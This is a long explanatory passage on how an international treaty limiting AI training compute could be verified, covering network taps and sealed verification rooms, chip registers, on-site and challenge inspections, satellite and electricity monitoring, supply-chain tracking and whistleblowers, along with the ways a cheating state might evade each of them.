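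The prover would also have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year if outgoing traffic ran at 40 gigabytes per second. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data center. They chose pessimistic assumptions, and sending several tokens together or compressing the records could reduce the total by orders of magnitude.

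The parties also have to agree on how much traffic each hash covers. A single hash for a whole month would take up almost no space, but the verifier would have to re-run the month's work to check it. If every token had its own hash and the formatting were predictable, the verifier could work out each token by trying all 200,000 or so in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, and suggest hashing at least ten together. Hashing 100 packets together would also prevent this guessing.

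The gateway's most important limitation is that it monitors only outside connections. It is supposed to stop an operator from getting the results of forbidden work out of the building, but it can't detect the work itself. It also doesn't restrict hidden messages coming in, because users can write whatever they like in their questions.

### Detecting work that stays inside the building

Power meters could help find hidden work by giving compute accounting a measurement from outside the prover's software. Baker and colleagues explain that undeclared work might raise the chips' power use above what the declared jobs need, or change the detailed pattern of the power readings.

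In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 chips, a forbidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP needs about 8 per cent of a year's capacity. If the operator did the run all at once, it would occupy every chip for 29 days and would be hard to miss. Spreading it over the year would add roughly 8 per cent to the data center's electricity use, which an ordinary meter is accurate enough to measure. But it is hard to predict how much electricity the data center should have used, and an error of 10 per cent would be enough to hide the run.

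Meters are even worse at showing what kind of work the chips did. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that detailed power data from inside a data center cannot reliably identify the work, even when the operator doesn't try to disguise it. Ansari's more encouraging figure for automatic classifiers comes from cooperative tests. Meters are therefore useful for a cap or a halt, where the amount of computation matters, but they can't enforce an inference-only rule without other methods.

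More precise monitoring also costs more. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip. Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so this would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less exact. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work, which probably means the early years of a treaty, before better algorithms make that share dangerous.

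Taps inside the cluster would give more direct evidence, since chips that train a model together exchange data in a distinctive way. But the hardware that carries the fastest connections is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips, and tapping all of it would require a redesign, which would remove the main advantage of external devices. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but capture less. Encryption between the chips would also make the taps useless unless the prover shared the keys.

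Cankaya would avoid most of these fast connections by drawing a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips and tapping only the cables that cross it. This works for inference, because one group can run a model alone. A large training run needs many groups at once, so the boundary would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample the fast connections at random. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is investigating whether simple fiber splitters can handle these speeds.

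Cankaya's design also includes an optional memory test. The verifier fills a group's entire memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a short deadline. If the machines return the correct data on time, they have no room left for anything else, so a secret training run would lose its weights unless the operator had saved them elsewhere. Filling the working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the built-in disks would take hours. The data center can't do its normal work during the test, so the verifier could only run it occasionally.

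### A neutral data center

Harack and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which narrow-purpose devices in the prover's network produce commitments and the parties examine samples of the underlying data in a secure facility. The facility would be in a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together, and neither could see the other's data there. The verifier could also bring secret tests there. A second version gets the commitments from confidential computing in existing chips. The parties could run both versions side by side, so that an attacker who broke one root of trust would still have to get past the other.

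One argument for narrow-purpose monitoring devices is that outsiders can check them more easily. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to inspect all of it without destroying it. A device that only hashes network traffic can use older, simpler chips, which rivals could manufacture together.

Choosing where to put the secure facility involves a trade-off. A neutral data center means protecting only one site, but secret data has to travel to it. Under Cankaya's plan, the data never leaves the prover's premises, even in encrypted form, but there might be dozens of sealed rooms to guard. A government with military models to protect will probably prefer to keep its data on its own premises. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the responsibilities within a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would provide and operate the computers, while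 somebody the prover trusts would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and check people on their way out.

Harack and colleagues also suggest a way to make the prover cooperate. The equipment would encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one from each side, and the verifier would hand over its key once the model had passed the checks. The prover would want to resolve any problems quickly, because it couldn't use the model it had paid for until then. But it would face a serious risk that the verifier could withhold the key for political reasons. The scheme also needs hardware that reliably encrypts the right data, so it shares that hardware's weaknesses.

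Proving only a sample of answers might eventually make zero-knowledge proofs practical enough to replace these facilities. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If all of these passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of all answers broke the rules. This is far more encouraging than the earlier estimate of 803 seconds per token, because Cankaya assumes that one 803-second proof covers the whole text of a request. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly as it has for small models.

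### How soon, and at what cost?

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that verifying compliance with rules on data centers could be possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They thought the external devices alone might take as little as several months to design, build and install. But they wrote that many questions remained about how hard it would be to use the network version on a large scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take.

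Cankaya aims for deployment within weeks or months, at a cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1 per cent. These design goals help engineers reject ideas that would be too slow or expensive, but they are not evidence that anyone can meet them. The Oxford figure of a few years is an expert forecast, and it isn't based on a working system either. The two timescales are also hard to compare, because Cankaya assumes that suppliers already make the parts, whereas the Oxford forecast includes research that nobody had done yet.

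The 1 per cent target looks hard to meet. If an installed AI chip costs \$40,000, a cluster of 100,000 costs \$4 billion, and 1 per cent of that is \$40 million. The disks in the pessimistic storage estimate would cost more than half of this, before counting taps and guards. More economical storage would help a lot, and 10 per cent, or \$400 million, would be ample.

### Where the scheme could fail

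The most serious technical problem is traffic that nobody can reproduce. Ideally, the verifier could recalculate everything that leaves the data center from what went in, but some of the traffic consists of remote logins, temperature readings and error messages, which can't be recalculated this way. Even the way a computer splits a file into packets varies from one transfer to the next. Cankaya reports that special networking software can remove the variation in packets, but treats the rest as an open question.

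A model's own answers are a bigger worry, because an operator can hide data in tolerated rounding differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a very large cluster could leak tens of megabits per second this way, enough to leak a large model within days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak. Exact re-execution would close it, and they cite software published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026 that makes a frontier model's results fully repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed. But that software also makes the results independent of batch size, which removes a clue that Cankaya wanted to use to find hidden requests.

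Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Small data centers would then need taps too. The sites would have to exchange updates through the taps. If two sites exchanged a full update for a model with 100 billion weights every ten minutes, at two bytes per weight, each would send about 10 petabytes a year. Storing that would be easy compared with the 1,260 petabytes above. Checking the updates would be harder, because the verifier would need matching records from every site, and one site might be in a country outside the treaty.

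The taps are also useless if data can leave by another route. Electronics give off radio waves and affect the power lines that supply them, and an operator could use either effect to send a signal. Cankaya argues that keeping such signals below a few kilobits per second would be enough, and much more realistic than blocking them completely. At one kilobit per second, a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each would take about 50 years to leave the building. A short but valuable result, such as the answer to a military question, could still get out. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there and even a few leaked bits might matter.

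All of this depends on guarded premises, because the verifier has to know that no cable bypasses the taps and that nobody has brought in a transmitter, which gets harder to rule out as transmitters get smaller. Cankaya's plan includes continuous monitoring of visitors, tap cables and the outside perimeter, and sensors that sound an alarm if the servers emit suspicious radio or acoustic signals. These sensors are for detecting leaks, not measuring computation. The shielding and power-line filters that governments use for secret facilities are mostly specialist products assembled by hand, so someone would have to develop cheaper versions for mass production. For military sites, Harack and colleagues propose research into data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location.

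Even an honest data center would set off false alarms. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect about 96 hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, based on failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3 model. Each failure could leave an answer unfinished. Re-runs will also sometimes fail for technical reasons. If a verifier re-ran 3,200 samples a day and one honest sample in 10,000 failed, it would have a false alarm about every three days. The parties would therefore often need the staged investigations that Cankaya proposes.

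### What engineers have built so far

Much of the equipment closely resembles devices already in commercial use, but the versions that a treaty needs are mostly still designs. The examples below come from Cankaya's survey of earlier work and from the ICML paper.

| Component | What exists | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its traffic | Taps that hold up when a hostile state runs the building |
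| Cleaning up traffic | Researchers at Rice University did this with a reprogrammed network switch | A version in fixed circuits, without software |
| The complete gateway | A Python simulation | A physical prototype |
| Checking results before release | TrustGuard, a prototype in which a small, simple device checks a processor's work | Several computers from rival states that check each other |
| Memory tests | Early experiments by Amodo Design | Proof that response times reveal which server holds the data |
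| Neutral data center | A proposal | A detailed plan, a site and a security regime that rivals accept |

The next step, a demonstration, would be fairly cheap. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think it could consist of one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, and would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They expect the electronics to scale up by adding more of the same equipment. Once the equipment is in real data centers, they expect the main challenges to be the security of the building and attempts by skilled testers to break the system. A laboratory demonstration would provide little evidence about the building's security.

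## What can declarations, regulators and inspectors establish?

Inspectors can already visit a data center, count its chips and compare the total with what the country declared, while network taps and sealed rooms still need engineering that nobody has finished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. Inspectors are much better at checking objects than calculations, which leave no visible trace on the machines.

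A treaty therefore has to give inspectors claims that they can check. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls this promise unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An inspector could much more easily check a claim such as "This building holds 10,000 H100s." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways to check them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Registers, inspectors and auditors presumably count as oversight. The paper cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more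 research and testing.

| Method | What it can reveal | Treaty duty it supports best |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Where the chips are and how many there are | Cap, by fixing the total capacity |
| Routine inspection | Whether the equipment and installed software match the register | Declaration and cap |
| Short-notice inspection | Whether a suspected site holds unregistered chips | Cap and halt |
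| Continuous presence | Changes to the equipment, and whether it is switched on | Inference only and halt |
| Auditors inside AI companies | Plans, budgets and the purpose of large jobs | Declaration and halt |

### A register of chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote detailed rules for registers and inspections in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist and that their numbers are best guesses, but many of the inspection rules would also suit a milder treaty.

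Under the draft, any connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with their location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and must then update it at least every 90 days. An operator with 10,000 chips could complete a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 29 days, so it could move the chips to a secret site, do the run and return them before the next update. The draft therefore requires 14 days' notice of any transfer, and approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips count as working until that body has arranged certification of their destruction, which stops an operator from hiding working chips by falsely reporting them as broken.

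The register lists only the chips a country declares, so a country can leave some off. But it makes violations much easier to prove. If inspectors find a large group of unregistered chips, the country has broken the treaty whatever the chips were doing, so nobody has to reconstruct a deleted training run.

### One visit to a declared data center

There seems to be no published protocol for inspecting an AI data center, so this example combines the draft's register with ordinary auditing practice. Suppose a country has declared 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight chips each.

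The inspectors first walk along the rows and count the servers. The operator's software can list the serial number of every chip, but the inspectors have no reason to trust it, and the chips themselves are hidden under heat sinks. They therefore choose servers at random, ask the staff to switch them off and open them, and compare the chips with the register. If the operator has emptied 125 of the servers to use 1,000 chips elsewhere, opening 30 gives a

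$$1-0.9^{30}\approx96\%$$

chance of finding at least one empty server. If only 1 per cent of the servers were empty, the chance would be 26 per cent. That matters less, because the missing 100 chips would need about eight years for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

The inspectors then check the power supply and the cables. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the servers need roughly 13 megawatts, plus cooling. If the building has a 30-megawatt supply, the operator has to explain what the rest is for. Tracing the cables shows which servers can work together on one job and whether any cable leads to a room that isn't on the plan.

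To check the software, the inspectors restart a sample of servers and request an attestation from each. Because they are on site, they can unplug a server's network cable to stop it from passing the request to a clean machine elsewhere. This ties each attestation to a particular server, although a rigged security processor could still sign a false one.

Finally, the inspectors put numbered seals on the racks and unused network ports and photograph them. At the next visit, a broken seal shows that somebody has opened a rack. But staff will often have to open racks for repairs. At the failure rate that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect, this data center would have about five hardware failures a day, or more than 400 between quarterly visits. The parties would need cameras and a record of every repair, or the seals would soon be of little use.

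### What the inspectors still would not know

Inspectors who visit a data center for a day can establish what equipment is in the building and, with less certainty, what software it starts. They learn almost nothing about what the equipment is used for, because a server looks much the same whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. They also see only that day's activity, so an operator who knows the date of the visit can schedule a forbidden run around it.

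Unannounced visits are better, but they would have to be frequent. The table gives the chance that at least one visit falls during a $10^{25}$ FLOP run, if inspectors choose the days of their visits at random.

| One-day visits a year | 29-day run on 10,000 chips | 3-day run on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 3% |
| 12 | 63% | 9% |
| 36 | 95% | 26% |

Even inspectors who arrived during the run would need software records or re-execution to recognise it. Routine inspections may therefore be most useful for counting chips, because compute accounting then has a count that doesn't come from the operator's software.

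### Inspectors who stay

Inspectors stationed permanently at a data center can see every chip that enters or leaves, watch repairs and notice new cables. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent. Scher and colleagues note that it allowed 13 years of inspections at designated sites, and that inspectors could continuously monitor the exits, weighing and sometimes x-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile.

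Permanent inspectors could enforce a halt most reliably if the data center were switched off. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring probably has flaws that owners could exploit, so a data center would need either continuous monitoring on site or a shutdown until the technology improves. An inspector with an electricity meter can easily confirm a shutdown. But a shutdown also stops all permitted work, which most governments would accept only if they greatly feared the alternative.

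To enforce an inference-only rule, inspectors could instead restrict the cables between servers. Training needs much faster connections than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. Suppose each server must send a 200-gigabyte update at every training step, as it might for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. A typical H100 server can send 3,200 gigabits per second, so this would take half a second. At 25 gigabits per second, the limit that Scher and colleagues use to define a networked cluster, it would take 64 seconds. Over 500,000 steps, the slower connection would add about a year. Inspectors could remove the fast cables, seal the ports and check them every day without learning anything about the model. New training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken this restriction, and the draft treaty bans research into methods that would allow such training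 outside monitored facilities.

The draft gives inspectors much more power over medium-sized training runs, those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, but may not take data or storage devices away. Either inspector can refuse the run or demand changes. This would give each country a veto over the other's medium-sized projects, which seems harder to accept than a duty to declare them. The inspectors would also need some assurance that the machines ran the approved code, so audited software would still be useful.

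### Inspections at short notice

Routine inspections cover sites that a country has declared. For undeclared sites, the draft borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state with credible information about a violation can request one, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of approval. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

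In twenty-four hours, an operator could stop a training run and erase the disks, but probably couldn't remove the hardware. The 1,250 servers in the example would weigh around 160 tonnes, and the operator would have to get them past the people searching vehicles. Challenge inspections are therefore better at enforcing the register than at proving what the chips did. They also require someone to know where to look, and that information comes largely from intelligence and whistleblowers.

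The rule for approving inspections is a serious weakness. The draft requires consensus in an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run independent verification efforts, with access to everything the technical body receives. A veto would at least be conspicuous, and a treaty could attach penalties to it. But if the draft is meant to work between two states that expect each other to cheat, neither should be able to block inspections of its own territory.

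### Auditors inside AI companies

An auditor based at an AI company may learn things that a visitor to the data center can't, such as which projects have large compute budgets, why managers want a run and whether they plan to continue it elsewhere. An inspector who only counted chips would not notice if a third of them went to a project that nobody at the company would describe.

MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organizations, including some that used to do AI research. Officials from both countries would also interview researchers, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to keep track of a significant share of them. These measures are meant mainly to enforce restrictions on AI research,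 but the same auditors could check declarations of training runs.

Some AI executives have proposed a domestic version. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants independent evaluators to have continuing, employee-level access while a company develops a model. The technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that US regulation does not require this. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but China's rules give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. Brundage (2026) argues for auditors on the ground that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety and security claims.

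The arrangement would be much more sensitive between rivals. A Chinese auditor at an American company would inevitably learn how the company trains its models, and could pass on the methods from memory. Auditors from other countries might be more acceptable, but the United States and China would then have to trust them. A government could also keep the auditors busy at a well-known company while it did the forbidden work in a military laboratory.

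### Regulators and cloud providers as reporters

Inspectors can get some of their information from cloud providers, which rent out computing power. These companies already know which customers used how many chips and for how long, because they charge for it. A national law could require them to report large customers to a regulator, which would pass the figures to the treaty body. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, describes such an arrangement, in which national laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare narrowly specified parts of these records with chip inventories, and request access if something looked wrong.

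Export controls might provide some of the practical experience. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for methods the United States could introduce within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. The US export-control agency, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods could also help monitor international agreements, although a treaty would have to apply them to chips inside the United States too.

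National regulators currently have little information to pass on. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, neither the US nor the Chinese government gets the information it needs from its leading AI companies. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only \$15 million a year. China's government has wide powers over technology companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. California has gone further. Under its law SB 53, companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies can verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). These gaps concern safety information, but a new duty to report compute would rely on many of the same institutions.

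Better-funded regulators would catch companies that broke the rules against their government's wishes, but would be much less useful if the government wanted the violation. A national company's secret training run might give the whole country an advantage, and the regulator who discovered it would work for that country's government. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay about a different treaty proposal, warns that regulators may lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law consistently. It calls true independence unrealistic in China and recommends aiming for competence, transparency and oversight. It cites nuclear power as a precedent, because international inspectors work in China alongside two Chinese agencies. However, China decides which civilian nuclear facilities to offer for inspection, so the precedent doesn't extend to anything it wants to hide.

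*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Foreign inspectors could repeat a random sample of the regulator's inspections. If the regulator reported chip counts for 40 sites and the foreign inspectors confirmed the counts at five of them, its other reports would become more believable. The treaty body could also seek reports from companies with less reason to protect the government. For example, an American chip supplier knows roughly what it sold to China, and a foreign cloud provider knows which Chinese companies rent its chips.

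### Nuclear safeguards as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for contradictions between what a state declares, what inspectors find, and what the agency learns from other sources, such as satellite images and other states' intelligence. Scher and colleagues give the example of North Korea, where the agency demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. For AI, the equivalent sources could be the chip register, inspection reports and suppliers' sales records. If suppliers had sold a country 60,000 chips and the register listed 55,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 5,000, even if they had found no problems at the declared sites.

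Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. They are separate objects with serial numbers, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, whereas uranium can be a powder or a gas that inspectors have to weigh and sample. But misuse of chips is harder to detect. Diverted plutonium is missing from where it should be, and enriching uranium changes its composition and can leave traces that inspectors find later. A chip can be used for a forbidden training run without leaving its rack and is physically unchanged afterwards, so inspectors can account for every chip and still miss the violation.

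The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also falls over time, whereas the quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant (the IAEA uses a fixed figure of 8 kilograms). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, or the treaty would have to restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft does.

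Finally, the treaty behind most IAEA inspections requires them only in countries without nuclear weapons. In a compute treaty, the two strongest powers would have to accept inspections themselves.

### Three inspections or seven

MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would invite the kind of argument the United States and the Soviet Union had in early 1963, when they were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical result, and inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides disagreed about other things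 too, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required intrusive inspections.

The article argues that inspections that provide more assurance can also expose more secrets, and that AI makes this problem worse. An inspector checking whether a run stayed below a threshold may ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its military. Better AI analysis helps the verifier find violations, but also helps it extract secrets from harmless-looking reports, including old ones it has stored. The host then has a reason to disclose less, and opponents of the treaty at home can use the resulting uncertainty to demand more inspections.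 Kimmel reports a similar reluctance in China, which may regard proposals modelled on arms control as a covert attempt to contain it.

The article's remedy is "filterability", which means that the parties would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host could check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture. Harack is more optimistic that new tools can verify compliance without exposing secrets. The risk from inspections depends a lot on what is being checked. Counting chips in a building that satellites have already photographed reveals little, but reading the training code exposes some of a company's most valuable knowledge. If governments can't agree on that kind of access, they could follow the 1963 treaty and limit the agreement to what they can check without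 it, for example by requiring registration of large data centers without regulating the work done in them.

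## How would hidden data centers and secret violations be found?

Audited software, re-execution, network taps and routine inspections apply only to declared data centers, so a country with a secret one could pass all these checks. Better monitoring of declared sites also gives a cheater more reason to build an undeclared one. To find undeclared sites, verifiers need other evidence, such as satellite images, electricity and sales records, and reports from people who know about the violation.

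*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. It classes five of them as national technical means, an arms-control term for a state's own ways of observing another state without its cooperation. These five are remote sensing (mostly by satellite), energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Of the other five, three are inspections and two rely on functions built into chips.

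### What satellite images can show

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs a lot of cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the research organization Epoch AI describes how it estimates a site's power capacity by measuring chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images. It then compares the estimate with permits and company statements. In 2026 it covered 99 large AI data centers this way.

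This kind of search misses a lot of AI compute even when nobody is hiding it. Epoch estimated in November 2025 that the sites it had found held 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch had concentrated on the largest sites, so a broader search would find more.

Images are more reliable for checking claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centers, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with their owners' announcements and reports inconsistencies. SatVu, a satellite company, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its thermal images show when a data center starts operating. If so, they could reveal that a supposedly idle site was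 in use. They are less useful when an operator disperses the heat.

How easily a hidden data center can be found depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a data center with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would look unusual. A data center with 1,000 chips needs the same cooling equipment as many hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

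The paper concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. This figure comes from a single open study, in which a classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites. But none of these buildings were disguised, so satellites could also miss larger data centers that are.

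False alarms would be common. If analysts screened 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would have 1,000 false alarms, but MIRI's draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Nuclear analysts have a similar problem. According to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, the visible signs of nuclear weapons work are so subtle and varied that no automatic method can tell whether a site is making weapons.

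Building a hidden data center may be easier to notice than running one. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged an underwater data center less likely than one built underground or disguised as other industry. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables that an underwater site needs, and outsiders can track those ships by their transponders. Large training runs also need constant repairs by hand, which would be very difficult under water.

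### The power demand of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data center operating in September 2026 had the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch estimates that a whole facility needs around 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, which brings the total to roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Teague and colleagues use a similar figure, about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s with their servers and network.

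The table also uses Epoch's rule of thumb that one gigawatt serves about a million American homes.

| Chips | Continuous demand | Equivalent in US homes | Comparable site | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,500 | Mid-sized hospital | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 15,000 | Paper mill or large university campus | Probably, if nobody disguised it |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 150,000 | Aluminium smelter making nearly 100,000 tonnes a year | Very probably, and hiding it would be difficult |

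Detection therefore becomes doubtful somewhere between about 6,500 and 8,300 chips, depending on whether the 10-megawatt limit includes cooling.

Electricity records can help where images are ambiguous. A data center typically uses a lot of power, and almost as much at night as during the day, unlike most commercial buildings. But cold stores, telephone exchanges, many factories and cryptocurrency mines (buildings full of computers that earn digital money) have the same pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an official count of 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine therefore has enough power for about 50,000 AI chips.

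If electricity records independently cleared 99 per cent of the 1,000 innocent suspects in the satellite example, ten would remain. More would remain in practice because the two signals overlap. A cryptocurrency mine, for example, has both heavy cooling and steady demand. The verifier would also have to get the records, and a utility in a suspected country would be unlikely to hand them over against its government's wishes, so spies might have to steal them. Published national totals are far too coarse to reveal a 15-megawatt building, although, as Wasil and colleagues note, economists have used mismatches between electricity use and reported growth to question China's economic statistics. A data center inside a power station might not appear in a utility's customer records.

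### Following the chips and the money

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centers. That supply chain depends on very few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a declared data center, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the treaty began.

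That initial search would be hard. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but a verifier could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million. A million H100s could do a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about seven hours. Even if investigators traced all but 1 per cent of the total, the missing 200,000 chips could do it in a day and a half. Sales records are therefore useful for ruling out a gigantic hidden cluster, but not one just large enough for such a run.

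Customs data would show whether a country had imported more chips than its declared data centers could use. A surplus could have an innocent explanation, such as stockpiles, spare parts or resale abroad, so somebody has to check where the chips went. The United States already does this for weapons exports through its Blue Lantern program, in which officials check buyers before a shipment and the use of the goods afterwards. Import records don't cover chips that a country makes itself, which is a serious gap in the case of China. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits.

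Banks could report unusual payments for AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering. In one case that Wasil and colleagues describe, a bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than \$100 million. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes similar checks at key points in the AI supply chain to find rogue data centers. It mentions a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement records to estimate how much computing power the country has.

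Most large payments for chips would be ordinary investment, and a buyer can use shell companies to hide its identity. Financial intelligence should work best against a private company that needs foreign banks. At \$40,000 per installed chip, 10,000 chips cost \$400 million, which a great power could pay from a secret budget through its own banks.

### National intelligence

Spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers can reveal things that have no outward sign, such as an order to start a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues group national intelligence with whistleblower programs and interviews because all three rely on the fact that it is hard to get many people to keep a secret. Of the three, intelligence depends least on the suspected country's cooperation.

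In nuclear verification, Baker and colleagues note, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. States with weak intelligence services could also benefit from other countries' intelligence. In a treaty between the United States and China, for example, a third country might trust each of them to look hard for the other's violations.

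Other states also have reason to doubt an accusation because of the accuser's motives, and they usually can't examine the evidence without exposing its source. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Much of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. A compute treaty would be safer if intelligence could justify an inspection but could not by itself establish a violation.

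### Whistleblowers

Building a frontier AI model takes a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors credited in the technical report for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know about a secret project, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers.

Suppose 500 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

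$$1-0.995^{500}\approx92\%.$$

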